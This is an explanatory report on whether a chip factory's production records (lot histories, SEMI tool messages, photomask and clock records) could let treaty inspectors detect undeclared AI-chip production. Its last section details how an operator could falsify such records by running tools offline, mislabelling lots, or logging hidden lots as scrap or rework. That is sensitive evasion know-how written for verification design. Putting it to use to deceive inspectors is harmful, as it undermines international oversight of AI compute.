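# Chip factory production records as evidence for treaty inspectors

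## Why inspectors might want a chip factory's own records

A chip factory, or fab, makes computer chips on discs of silicon. Its software records where each batch of discs goes and what each machine does to it, and the factory could not run without these records. Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but none is in force. If governments signed one, inspectors would need to know whether a factory had made more AI chips than its owner reported. The factory's own records would be an obvious source, but the owner writes and stores them.

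### Fabs, wafers, lots and photomasks

Chips are made on wafers, which are discs 300 millimetres across in a modern fab. Machines called tools coat each wafer with a thin film, print a pattern on the film with light, etch the pattern in, and repeat the cycle to build up the circuits layer by layer. Wafers move through the building in lots, usually of 25, and each lot travels in a closed, machine-readable box called a carrier. At the end a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, and workers package and test them, often at another site. The worked examples use an invented fab that starts 2,000 declared lots a month, takes 2.5 months to finish each lot, and has software that records 1,000 steps per lot.

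The lithography tool, which prints the pattern on the wafer, projects it from a plate called a photomask. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and together they determine which chip the fab makes. The Council for Science and Technology (CST), which advises the British government, compares the chip designer to an architect and the manufacturer to a building firm that works from the architect's drawings. The masks correspond to those drawings, and one manufacturer can make chips for many designers at once. Some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt to the development of AI that surpasses humans.

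An operator, meaning the company that runs the fab or the state behind it, could declare the fab, admit inspectors and report its permitted products, then start a few more lots with the masks for an AI chip. Those wafers would be an undeclared run, meaning that a declared fab processes them but the operator leaves them out of its report or describes them there as something else.

A small undeclared production run could supply enough chips for a prohibited AI training run. Suppose the invented fab starts 20 undeclared lots a month (500 wafers) on top of its 2,000 declared lots. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI chips, so if half of them work, the operator gains 15,000 chips a month. The MIRI draft would confine any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (the H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022) to declared and monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues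 calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which their draft prohibits a training run. On the same assumptions, 15,000 chips of that speed would need about 19 hours. A real cheat would take longer, since it would also have to find memory, packaging and servers in secret and would lose some speed in linking so many chips. Even if training took ten times as long, it would finish in about eight days.

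The operator could build a secret fab instead, but that is probably harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips and judge that a covert supply chain would be very difficult to build. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced processes depend on. A declared fab already has the machines, the trained staff and a legitimate reason to use so much electricity. A total ban on new AI chips would not remove the problem either. Scher and colleagues, who consider such a ban as a fallback, observe that someone would still have to confirm that the remaining fabs produced only other kinds of chip.

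### What published proposals would have inspectors do in a fab

The simplest check is on capacity. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could identify the kinds of chip a site can make from its lithography machines, and estimate the most it could produce from its floor area or the number of those machines. This check would expose a factory that reported only half its output. It would almost certainly miss the 20 lots in the example, because maintenance, scrap and changes in product mix can shift a fab's monthly output by more than 1%.

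Wasil and colleagues also propose that inspectors examine a sample of chips, potentially midway through production, to check for the control mechanisms that an agreement might require. This could also reveal chips that should not be there. With a production time of 2.5 months, the invented fab has about 5,050 lots on its floor at any moment, of which 50 are undeclared. An inspector who drew 100 lots at random would have roughly a 63% chance of picking at least one undeclared lot. But to draw at random, the inspector needs a list of the lots on the floor, and that list is in the fab's software. If the operator has removed the 50 lots from it, the chance falls to zero no matter how many lots the inspector draws. Physical sampling therefore depends on the records unless inspectors can count the carriers themselves.

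Scher and Thiergart ask for more access. They propose that inspectors use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production, and they rate all this as highly feasible within a year. They also propose a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. This comes close to using production records, but they leave the details of tracking production to future work, and the firms under inspection would write the documents themselves.

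The MIRI draft treaty would require monitoring of AI chip production from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. The parties could cap yearly output, and AI chip production would stop at any plant where monitoring was not feasible. The methods would go into an annex that Scher and colleagues have not written. They cite as precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which for thirteen years let inspectors at the gates of former missile factories weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. The precedent fits chip factories poorly because wafers are so small. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 125 grams, so the 500 undeclared wafers in the example would weigh about 63 kilograms in total, and they would leave by the same gate as 50,000 legitimate ones. Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's outward appearance reveals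 little about its function, but say current AI chips are easy to identify by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix-multiplying circuits. However, the memory is added only in packaging, after the wafer has left the fab. Inside the fab, an inspector would have to recognise the circuits on a half-built wafer or know which masks the lithography tools had used.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the tightest controls on production. They would apply to a plant making a small security processor that sits beside an AI chip and enforces agreed rules. An international body would oversee the plant. Its representatives would watch through cameras, and laboratories would image finished chips in detail to compare them with the design. Manufacturing tools might also be locked to that design, so that changing the product would need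 a representative's authorisation. An attacker would then have to compromise several tools unnoticed and also defeat the random selection of chips for testing. These controls suit a plant with a single product. In a fab that switches between customers' designs all day, representatives would face constant requests to authorise changes and would need a way to tell whether each one was honest.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues start from the use of chips and ask how a state could show that all its large-scale computing is accounted for. One of their four subgoals is to verify that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of AI chips. An undeclared production run would supply such a collection. They also argue that a cheat will target whichever subgoal has the lowest chance of detection, so strong monitoring of known data centres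 does little good if unrecorded chips can leave a fab. Of their six proposed layers of verification, the three that rely on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence) could cover a fab as readily as a data centre, though they call the effectiveness of all three unclear.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, maps the possible attacks on a chip from design to finished product and concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends layered checks, strictest for the most critical chips, with neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. The paper is mainly concerned with hardware integrity, meaning whether a chip is what its buyer believes it to be, but a treaty inspector also has to account for undeclared chips.

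Production records thus have a small place in these proposals and little practical history as treaty evidence. Wasil and colleagues and the MIRI draft cite chemical plants, missile factories and nuclear sites as precedents for on-site monitoring, but no trial of a chip fab's records. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons review a plant's records as part of each visit. The closest practice in the chip industry is "quantifiable assurance", a domestic U.S. Department of Defense strategy for protecting chip designs. According to a congressional committee's July 2022 account, quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, it relies on data that commercial fabs already generate at each step. The strategy depends on partnership with the manufacturers, which an inspector could not count on. The data for a more demanding system may already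 exist. The blogger nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most AI chips, very likely has a list of every one.

### Integrity, completeness and truthfulness

Before inspectors could rely on a fab's records, the records would need three properties, any one of which can be absent even when the other two are present. Integrity means that nobody has changed the records since the software wrote them. Completeness means that no records are missing. Truthfulness means that each record was accurate when it was written.

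Suppose the invented fab processes a wafer lot with AI chip masks and records it correctly. A week later, before the monthly report goes out, an engineer with administrator rights changes the product name and mask numbers in the record to those of a smartphone chip. Every lot still has a record, and every record was accurate when the software wrote it, so only integrity has failed.

Records can be accurate and unaltered but still incomplete. Suppose a factory's software correctly records 2,020 lots, but the operator gives inspectors the records of only 2,000. The inspectors could check each record for alteration, compare it with the wafers in the carrier, and find nothing wrong. To detect the omission, they would need some reason to think lots were missing, such as a gap in the numbering or a tool that was busier than 2,000 lots can explain.

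Records can also be false from the start. Staff could register an AI chip lot as a smartphone lot before its first step and put the AI chip's mask in a holder labeled for the smartphone mask. The lithography tool would read the label and log the wrong mask. All 2,020 lots would then appear in the report and nobody would have altered a record, but the records for 20 lots would be false throughout. Better protection of the archive would only preserve the false records. An agreement that requires "secure" records without specifying whether they must be accurate or only unaltered could allow this.

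### The owner as suspect

Security specialists who work on fabs mostly try to protect the owner from rogue employees, careless subcontractors and network thieves. SEMI, the industry's trade association, has published an account of traceability as a chain of evidence, with cryptographic links between process steps. The dangers it lists are hidden malicious circuits, leaked designs and counterfeits. An honest owner has good reason to want such a chain, and can be trusted to hold the passwords, run the servers and investigate anomalies, because it loses money when something goes wrong.

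Some research does distrust the factory. Most chip designers now hire an outside fab, called a foundry. *ASSURE* (2020), a paper on concealing a design from the foundry that builds it, addresses the threat of a rogue there who reverse-engineers the chip and steals or copies it. Designers can defend against this with methods such as split manufacturing, in which different foundries each build part of the chip. But these defences need an honest designer with something to lose. In an undeclared run, the designer may be an accomplice or belong to the same state as the fab, in which case there is no injured customer to complain.

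Treaty inspection faces a harsher threat model. The operator owns the building, servers, clocks and archive, decides who has administrator rights, and can instruct its engineers to lie. A state behind it may also be able to silence witnesses and pressure equipment suppliers' local staff. Scher and Thiergart assume governments willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, and their approach does not assume that the monitored party's information is truthful. Baker and colleagues describe a "Prover" who may try to prove its compliance falsely. Inspectors have some leverage. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and the same rule could cover an operator whose servers keep failing in the weeks inspectors ask about.

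Under these assumptions, inspectors cannot expect records to be impossible to falsify. Scher and Thiergart set a more practical standard, that verification should raise the cost of cheating by several orders of magnitude and make it difficult to lie without getting caught. Fab records are promising by that standard because the operator needs them too. A lot that misses a step or repeats one is usually scrap, so the operator has to know where each undeclared lot is and which step comes next. An operator making 20 undeclared lots a month, at 1,000 steps each, would have to hide or relabel about 20,000 steps a month among two million declared ones and still produce working chips.

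## The records made as a wafer moves through a fab

As a wafer lot moves through a fab, computers create records at several levels. *A Reference Model and Patterns for Production Event Data Enrichment* (2025), a study of data from several kinds of factory, distinguishes between data from production management software, data registered at a single machine, and sensor readings. A wafer fab produces all three, and different systems write them, often to different databases.

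### The central software and its messages

The fab's central software is the manufacturing execution system (MES). For each product, it stores a route (the ordered list of steps) and a recipe for each step (the settings the tool will follow). As a lot moves along its route, the MES records the tool, recipe and time for each step. These records form the lot history, which an inspector would probably ask for first.

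No fab could manage this by hand, because forming the transistors alone takes more than 100 steps, each of which has to happen at the right time with the right settings (Sakamoto, *Introduction to SEMI's Communication Standards*). The software also decides which lot a tool takes next. There can be thousands of candidates, and limits such as avoiding corrosion restrict the choice (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026, *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*).

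The MES and the tools exchange messages using a group of SEMI standards called SECS/GEM. SECS-II (SEMI E5) defines the messages, GEM (E30) defines how a tool should use them, and HSMS (E37) carries them over an ordinary computer network. According to Sakamoto, a tool reports that a wafer has arrived, the factory software sends the processing conditions and a start command, and the tool reports when processing starts and finishes. The factory software then moves the lot to its next step. Most of a lot history therefore comes from tool messages. SECS/GEM is uniform but has little built-in security.

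For 300-millimetre wafers, the industry added GEM300, a group of standards covering carriers, jobs and individual wafers. According to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E30*, every 300-millimetre fab requires its tools to comply, and some 200-millimetre fabs also use the standards. PDF Solutions sells software for this purpose, but wide adoption is plausible because a fab buys tools from many suppliers and must connect them. An inspector could expect to find the same basic kinds of record in any modern fab.

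### From release to the load port

A lot's record begins when staff or planning software release the lot into the manufacturing execution system (MES). The MES gives the lot an identity number and attaches a product name, a route and the codes marked on its 25 wafers. The operator supplies the product name, which no sensor checks at this point, and the MES copies it into the lot's later entries. Tool messages concern physical events, so they are better evidence than the product name of what happened to the wafers.

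In a 300-millimetre fab, automated vehicles, usually on ceiling rails, move the wafer carriers between tools. The software that controls the vehicles logs each pickup and delivery with the carrier's identity, the two locations and the time. This log generally does not need to include the product name. At the tool, a vehicle sets the carrier on a load port, the shelf through which the tool takes in wafers. SEMI E84 defines the electrical signals for this handover.

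The tool then reads the carrier's identity code, checks which slots hold wafers, and sends both results to the factory software, which compares them with what should have arrived. SEMI E87 governs this exchange. 3D InCites' *GEM and GEM300 Adoption* explains that E87 also allows for carriers with no identity code and for readers that are out of service. If a carrier has no code, the factory software can assign one. An inspector would therefore need to know whether a code in the records came from a reader or from the software.

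The factory software directs a tool by creating a process job (SEMI E40), which lists the wafers and names the recipe. The job can also override some of the recipe's default settings, so a recipe name in the lot history may not fully describe what the tool did. A control job (E94) groups process jobs and sets where the wafers go afterwards. Wafers can arrive in one carrier and leave in another, so a carrier number identifies a lot only for a limited time, and following a lot through the fab requires following its wafers.

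### Inside the tool

While a wafer is inside a tool, the tool tracks it under the SEMI E90 standard. Each time the wafer moves, such as from its slot to a robot arm, the tool records the new location and the time. If the tool can read the code on the wafer, the factory can also confirm the wafer's identity before processing and reject one that does not belong. SEMI requires the tool to track only the wafers inside it and leaves the wider management of wafer information to the factory system. A wafer's complete path is therefore recorded only in the factory's databases or in the combined logs of all the tools it visited.

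The photomask record is the most informative for an agreement on AI chips, because the masks determine which chip the fab makes. SEMI E109 standardises how lithography tools, mask inspection tools and mask storage report the arrival of a mask in its protective pod, the identity of pod and mask, movements inside the tool, and how much each mask has been used. A lithography tool keeps a small internal library of masks, so a mask can stay inside it for many lots. The record relies on the mask's identity code, so a swapped label would make it false.

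Tools also record whether they are working. Under SEMI's E116 standard, a tool tracks its own state and that of its main modules, without input from staff or the factory software, and reports how long it spent in each state. *E116 Process State Model*, a page from the manual for Critical Manufacturing's MES, shows the MES translating the tool's "idle" to standby, "busy" to productive and "blocked" to unscheduled downtime. Only the MES can supply the purpose of the busy time, such as whether the tool was processing a customer's lot or an engineering trial. An undeclared lot would make the tool busy whichever purpose the MES recorded.

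Sensor traces, a level below these event records, are continuous readings of quantities such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. In *Semiconductor Factory and Equipment Clock Synchronization for e-Manufacturing* (2004), Li and Van Eck expected 300 to 10,000 data points a second. Semiconductor Engineering's *IC Equipment Communication Standards Struggle As Data Volumes Grow* describes factories collecting such data through a separate standard interface and feeding it to analysis software. In *Unlocking Equipment Data Potential*, Park, Viswanath and Fuchigami cite a finding that advanced fabs actively use less than 30% of the available tool parameters, so an inspector could not assume that a fab had saved the rest.

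A trace is useful as evidence only if it includes a time and identifies the lot. Semiconductor Engineering's *High-Quality Data Needed To Better Utilize Fab Data Streams* notes that staff doing ordinary engineering work also need time stamps and other context to merge data from different sources.

### Measurement, wafer test and the die's identity number

Between processing steps, the fab measures some of its wafers. After lithography, for example, a tool checks the width of the printed lines and how well the new pattern lines up with the layer beneath it. The fab usually stores the results in an engineering database by lot, wafer and step. The measuring recipe must include the positions of the chips on the wafer, so it contains information about the product as well as the process. A wafer with about 60 large AI chips has a very different grid from one with several hundred smartphone chips.

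When the last layer is complete, a machine called a prober presses fine needles onto each die (a chip on the uncut wafer), and a tester checks whether the die works. The result is a wafer map, a grid with a pass or fail code for each die. PDF Solutions' *Test Standards* lists separate communication standards for the prober (E130) and the tester (E122), and PDF Solutions' *Front End Process Standards* includes one for wafer maps (E142). An inspector could read the number and arrangement of the dies directly from the wafer map.

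Many makers of advanced chips also burn an identity number into each die at this stage. The tester blows fuses in a pattern that typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position. This is the only record in the sequence that leaves the fab inside the product. An inspector who found a chip in a data centre could read the number and ask the fab for that lot's history. If the fab had none, the inspector would have evidence of a missing record without searching the fab's databases. But the maker chooses the number, so an operator planning an undeclared run could burn in a false one or leave the fuses blank.

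### One lithography step in linked records

The table below follows an invented lot through a simplified lithography step. Bold type marks the fields that link one entry to another.

| Time | Record and its writer | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04 | Transport log (transport software) | Vehicle 112 delivers carrier **C0917** to tool **LT07** |
| 02:10:31 | Carrier arrival, E87 (tool) | **LT07** reads carrier **C0917**; 25 slots full |
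| 02:11:02 | Process job, E40 (MES) | Job **PJ8840** for **LT07**: carrier **C0917**, slots 1–25, recipe **R35** |
| 02:12:15 | Photomask movement, E109 (tool) | **LT07** moves mask **M4471** from its library to the exposure position |
| 02:13:40 | Equipment state, E116 (tool) | **LT07** changes from idle to busy |
| 02:13:40 | Wafer movement, E90 (tool) | Wafer **W01**, from carrier **C0917**, reaches the exposure stage of **LT07** |
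| 02:13:40 to 02:21:10 | Sensor trace (tool) | Light dose and focus for job **PJ8840** |
| 02:21:10 | Equipment state, E116 (tool) | **LT07** changes from busy to idle |
| 02:23:05 | Lot history (MES) | Lot **L48213**, wafers **W01–W25**, step **412**, tool **LT07**, recipe **R35**, carrier **C0917** |
| 03:05:20 | Measurement (measuring tool) | Lot **L48213**, wafers **W03** and **W12**, step **412**: alignment within limits |

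Suppose an inspector wants to know which lot tool LT07 exposed with mask M4471. The photomask entry gives the mask, the tool and the time, but no lot number. The inspector looks for the job that LT07 ran just after 02:12:15 and finds PJ8840, which lists carrier C0917. The lot history shows that lot L48213 was in that carrier at the time, and the MES gives the lot's product name. The inspector can then ask which product the mask is for. If the mask is for an AI chip but the lot's product name is for a smartphone chip, one of the records is wrong.

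The inspector links the mask entry to the job entry by matching the tool and the time, the only fields the two entries share. Equipment-state entries can be linked to the other records only in the same way. The method therefore works only if the clocks that timestamp the entries agree.

### Why the clocks have to agree

In a study for the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, Li and Van Eck report that an ordinary PC clock, left uncorrected, can drift by minutes a day. Delays inside a tool added further error. One supplier had seen time-stamp lags of 100 milliseconds to two minutes within a single piece of equipment.

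In the example above, the tool exposes 25 wafers in seven and a half minutes, or one every 18 seconds, so a two-minute error covers six or seven wafers. If one lot followed another without a pause and the tool changed masks between them, the error could lead an inspector to assign the new mask to the last wafers of the earlier lot.

SEMI E148, first published in 2007, sets out how the fab's clocks should synchronise. SEMI specifies the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which office computers also use. A tool sends a request to a time server and notes the time, t1. The server notes when the request arrives, t2, and when it replies, t3. The tool notes when the reply comes back, t4. If the message takes equally long in each direction, the tool's clock is behind the server's by

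((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2.

Suppose the tool sends its request at 0.000 seconds on its own clock. The server receives it at 2.003 and replies at 2.004 on the server's clock, and the reply reaches the tool at 0.007 on the tool's clock. The formula gives (2.003 + 1.997) / 2, so the tool's clock is two seconds slow. Unequal delays in the two directions cause an error, but it is small on a local network. Li-Baboud (2006), in *Using NTP*, puts the accuracy of a well-designed arrangement at about a millisecond.

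E148 also requires each system to make its current time and synchronisation status available in a standard form. According to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E148 Standard*, the time format includes the time zone. If the fab saved the status information, an inspector could use it to check whether a tool's clock was synchronised when the tool wrote an entry.

Timestamps can be wrong even when a fab's clocks are synchronised. A tool may stamp a message when it sends the message rather than when the event happened, which is why Li and Van Eck recommend stamping data when it is created. The operator also runs the fab's time server, and if that server were wrong, every clock in the fab could be wrong by the same amount. Inspectors could check for this by comparing the server with their own clock.

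According to Li and Van Eck, poor time stamps delayed the findings on the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States for weeks, because investigators had to reconstruct the order of events by cross-checking records from different power companies. A fab has its own reasons to keep accurate time stamps, since engineers tracing a fault need to know which event came first. Inspectors would therefore benefit from a system that the operator already maintains for itself.

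### Records from two real fabs

Researchers have described the production records of two working fabs in some detail. Both process 200-millimetre wafers and neither makes advanced AI chips, but their records have the same basic structure as those of a newer plant.

*Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (Manafzadeh Dizbin, 2020) studies a Bosch plant in Reutlingen, Germany, that makes sensors for cars and consumer electronics. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues, 2026) looks for bottlenecks on a line run by the disk-drive maker Seagate.

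| | Bosch | Seagate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2018 | 11 June to 11 August 2025 |
| Lots | 16,305 production lots, plus test and engineering lots | 22 |
| Records | 17.2 million, of which 10.3 million for production lots | 10,865 |
| Tools | 500 | 186 |
| Steps per lot | About 633 records per production lot, on average | Median route of 646 steps |
| Times for each step | Arrival in the queue, start (track-in), end (track-out) | Total time, split into 14 parts such as processing, waiting and rework |

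One row of the Bosch data illustrates a lot history. Lot C93674.1, of product CMP211BC_2.01, joined the queue for tool NN117 in the diffusion area at 00:41:10 on 17 September 2018. The tool took it in at 00:52:26, ran recipe SOG02.03 and released it at 00:55:16. Other fields give the layer under construction and the number of wafers in the lot at the start and end of the step, so a reader can see where wafers left the lot.

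Each lot's entries also form a chain, because the time a lot joins the queue for one step is the time it left the step before. Manafzadeh Dizbin can therefore calculate a lot's total time in the fab either by adding up the time for every step or by subtracting the first queue time from the last track-out time, and the two results should match. If somebody deleted a step in the middle and left the neighbouring times alone, the sum would fall short by the length of that step. Deleting the whole lot would not create this mismatch.

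The fields listed for the Bosch data do not include the photomask. An inspector who received only these records would see a product name and a recipe, both of which the operator assigns, but not which mask the tool used. The lithography tools or the mask-management software would have to supply that information. An agreement that gave inspectors access only to "lot histories" could leave out the record that identifies the chip most directly.

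About 40% of the Bosch rows belong to lots that were never meant for sale. These include test lots, which staff use to check tools, and engineering lots, which they use to develop new processes. If a rule required the operator to report only lots for sale, the operator could hide an undeclared run by labelling it as engineering work. Inspectors would therefore need the records of every lot, whatever its label.

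Inspectors could not detect a small undeclared run from totals alone. The Bosch plant released an average of 46.1 lots a day, with a standard deviation of 6.85. If each day varied independently, the total for a 30-day month would have a standard deviation of about 38 lots, so an extra 20 lots would be well within the normal variation. The number of steps per lot also varies, because some lots need additional inspections or repeat steps, so inspectors could not expect every lot of a product to have the same number of records.

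The Seagate file is much smaller but more detailed, with 40 columns. Lots spent an average of 23.4 days on the line, and only 20.2% of that time was processing. The file has about 494 records per lot, well below the median route of 646 steps, so it probably does not cover the whole route of every lot. In 4% of records, the recorded parts of the time did not add up to the total. Before inspectors could treat a missing step as suspicious, the fab would have to tell them how often its ordinary records are incomplete.

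The MES also lacked some data that Rahman and colleagues needed. One established method for finding bottlenecks requires the times when each tool was active, but their data had times only for lots and steps, so they had to estimate tool activity from the processing times. To check whether a tool had been busier than its declared lots could explain, an inspector would also need the tool's own state records. Manafzadeh Dizbin reports that Bosch kept these in a different database from the lot histories, and that combining such databases required close help from the experts in each production area.

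Data quality also varies within a company. Manafzadeh Dizbin chose the 200-millimetre line because it was more automated than the plant's 150-millimetre line. Manafzadeh Dizbin also left out the later stages, where workers cut, package and test the chips, because the data there might be less reliable. Inspectors could therefore expect better records from an advanced fab than from the packaging plants that receive its wafers.

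### Two million records a month, and who holds them

With 2,000 declared lots a month and 1,000 steps per lot, the hypothetical fab's MES writes 2 million lot-step records a month, or about one every 1.3 seconds. That volume is realistic, since the Bosch plant recorded about 1.4 million a month.

The Bosch file takes up 3.7 gigabytes, or about 215 bytes per row. At that size, the invented fab's lot histories would take up about 430 megabytes a month, which would fit on a memory stick. Wafer-level records are much larger. If every wafer in a lot goes through every step and each tool records at least its entry and exit, the fab produces at least 100 million movement records a month. Sensor traces would take up far more space still.

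Inspectors could narrow their search by starting with lithography, which uses far fewer tools than the full process and involves a mask on every pass. If each lot passes through lithography 70 times, the declared lots account for 140,000 passes a month and the undeclared lots for 1,400.

The value of these records as evidence depends on who can alter them and how long fabs keep them. Each fab sets its own retention periods, so those in the table are rough estimates. Contracts may also change who receives copies.

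| Record | Writer | Who can change it | How long the fab keeps it | Copies outside the fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot history | MES, from tool messages and staff entries | MES administrators | Years | Customers may get progress reports on their own lots |
| Carrier arrivals and jobs (E87, E40, E94) | Tools and MES | Administrators of either system | Years in the MES, often weeks in the tool | Rare |
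| Wafer movement (E90) | Tool | Fab engineers with access to the tool or its database; service staff | Weeks to months | Tool maker, in some cases |
| Photomask use (E109) | Lithography tool and mask-management software | Administrators of either system | Often years in the software, weeks in the tool | The mask maker has a record of the mask, but not of its use |
| Equipment state (E116) | Tool | Fab engineers and database administrators | Months to years | Tool maker, in some cases |
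| Transport log | Transport software | Its administrators | Weeks to months | Rare |
| Sensor traces | Tools and added sensors | Database administrators | Weeks to months in full, longer as summaries | Tool maker, in some cases |
| Measurements | Measuring tools | Database administrators | Years | Customers may get summaries |
| Wafer-test data | Prober and tester | The fab or a separate test company | Years | Usually the customer, and the test company if there is one |
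| Die identity number | Tester, in the chip's fuses | Nobody can restore a blown fuse | As long as the chip exists | Whoever has the chip |

Short retention periods would be a problem for inspectors because chips take so long to make. Suppose each tool overwrites its own log after 30 days. A lot in the invented fab takes about 75 days to finish, so the entries from its first 45 days would be gone by the time it reached wafer test. Only about 400 of its 1,000 steps would still have a record in a tool's own log. An agreement would have to set a minimum retention period before the first inspection, because erased entries could not be recovered later.

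The operator, or staff who answer to it, can alter almost every record in the table. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Factory Integration* (2023) lists protecting recipes and tool settings from unauthorised viewing or change, including by tool makers and other suppliers, as a security problem. Controls against unauthorised access would not stop an administrator from editing a lot history on the operator's instructions, because the administrator is authorised to make the change.

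## How an operator could falsify the records

An operator has five basic ways to keep an undeclared run out of the records that inspectors see. It can run tools disconnected from the factory software. It can let the software track the wafers under a false description. It can edit the databases after the wafers have gone. It can make the first record false, by forging the messages between tools and factory software or by altering the software inside a tool. Or it can keep accurate records for its own use and give inspectors a different set. A careful operator would probably combine some of these, so inspectors need to know what each one requires and what evidence it leaves.

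### The entries that one hidden lot creates

The invented fab's 20 undeclared lots go through about 20,000 lot-steps a month, or about one every two minutes around the clock. Each lot-step creates at least 58 entries across several systems, not counting sensor traces, measurements and photomask records. The MES adds one row to the lot history and issues a process job and a control job. The transport software logs a pickup and a delivery. The tool logs the carrier's arrival, a change from idle to busy, a change back, and at least 50 wafer movements as 25 wafers enter and leave.

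A hidden lot with 1,000 steps therefore leaves about 58,000 entries, and 20 lots leave about 1.16 million a month. These are only 1% of the entries the fab creates, but they are spread across databases run by different people, and many of them refer to one another. The operator has to find all of a lot's entries to remove it completely, but may have to falsify very few to disguise it.

### Running tools offline

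A technician can take any tool that follows the GEM standard offline, which leaves the factory software with almost no data from it. Cimetrix, whose software connects tools to factory systems, describes three levels of control. In the remote state, the factory software can start and stop the tool. In the local state, a technician runs the tool while the factory software continues to collect data. In the offline state, the technician has complete control. GEM requires each tool to have a switch, often a button on its screen, that takes it offline. Once a technician has pressed it, the factory software cannot bring the tool back online. This rule protects staff from a tool that changes state unexpectedly on a remote command.

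GEM's spooling feature lets a tool store its messages when a connection fails and send them later. But a tool does not spool while it is offline, so the MES never receives the missing events, even after the technician puts the tool back online.

Hiding a whole route this way would take a lot of labour. The MES would not send vehicles for lots that were not in its records, so staff would have to carry the hidden lots between tools by hand, about 670 times a day. If each trip took ten minutes, the carrying would fill about 14 eight-hour shifts a day, and technicians would also have to select the right recipe at every tool. If each step occupied a tool for half an hour on average, the hidden lots would need 10,000 hours of offline tool time a month, equivalent to 14 tools running offline around the clock.

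The operator could instead use the offline state only for the steps with the most revealing records. At seven and a half minutes per lot, the 1,400 hidden lithography passes take about 175 hours a month. Technicians could run those passes offline, so that the MES received no report of the photomask, and type the start and end times into the lot history by hand. The other 930 or so steps of each lot could run normally under a false product name.

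If an operator ran a tool offline, the factory's records would be incomplete, because the manufacturing execution system (MES) would not record everything the tool did. An offline tool still has to track its wafers, so its own log probably continues, and somebody would have to erase it or wait for the tool to overwrite it. The MES may also record that the tool went offline. Critical Manufacturing's *Gem Control State* describes a system in which each tool has an attribute that holds its current control state, and the software can start a set procedure whenever that state changes. Inspectors would want the history of that attribute as well as its present value. Honest fabs also take tools offline for repairs and other reasons, so a long offline period would be suspicious mainly when no maintenance record explained it.

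### Real wafers under a false description

It is much easier for an operator to track the hidden lots in the manufacturing execution system (MES) under false descriptions than to keep them out of it. Vehicles still deliver the carriers, tools still run the recipes the MES selects, and engineers can still find a lot when something goes wrong. Most floor staff handle closed carriers and need not know that anything is unusual.

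In the earlier example, staff register an AI chip lot as an existing smartphone chip and swap the labels on its masks. The product name would then be false in 1,000 rows of the lot history, and the mask number would be false in about 70 lithography entries. The other 57,000 or so entries for that lot would be true, and nobody would have to edit any records.

If the fab also makes the real smartphone chip, swapping labels would give two sets of masks the same codes, and the mask-management software would probably flag the duplicates. The operator can avoid this by inventing a cover product with its own code, route, recipes and masks, and telling inspectors that the code stands for a smartphone chip. A product code is an arbitrary string, like CMP211BC_2.01 in the Bosch data, and does not reveal which chip it refers to. Every entry in the fab's databases could then be accurate, with the only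 false statement in the declaration that explains the code.

Mislabelling a lot is therefore far easier than omitting it. An operator that omits a lot has to remove about 58,000 entries and then account for the tool time, transport trips and carriers that the lot used. An operator that mislabels it falsifies only the pattern recorded for the wafers and can leave all of those entries alone, because the tools really were busy at those times and the vehicles really did make those trips.

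This kind of falsification makes the records untrue, and its main trace is the chip pattern, which appears on the masks, in the measuring recipes, on the wafer map and on the wafers themselves. The fab's recorded output also has to be plausible. If the operator recorded 500 wafers a month as smartphone chips, at about 500 chips per wafer, they should yield up to 250,000 chips a month, and the operator would need a customer who appeared to receive them.

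Other labels would remove the need for a customer, but each covers only part of what a hidden lot does.

Staff could record the lot as scrapped after its last step and remove the wafers. All the earlier process entries would be true, and the scrap rate would rise by about one lot in a hundred. Staff could not record the lot as scrapped any earlier, because the MES would then have no live lot to attach the remaining steps to. The record would show a scrapped lot with good measurements. Inspectors could also ask to see the scrapped wafers, as part of the inventory audits that Scher and Thiergart include in fab inspection.

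**Rework.** When a printed pattern is out of position, a fab can strip off the light-sensitive coating and print the pattern again. Staff could log a hidden lot's lithography passes as repeats for declared lots, which would add 1,400 passes to the 140,000 that the declared lots need. Rework would do little to hide the lot at most other steps, because a fab cannot put back material that it has etched away.

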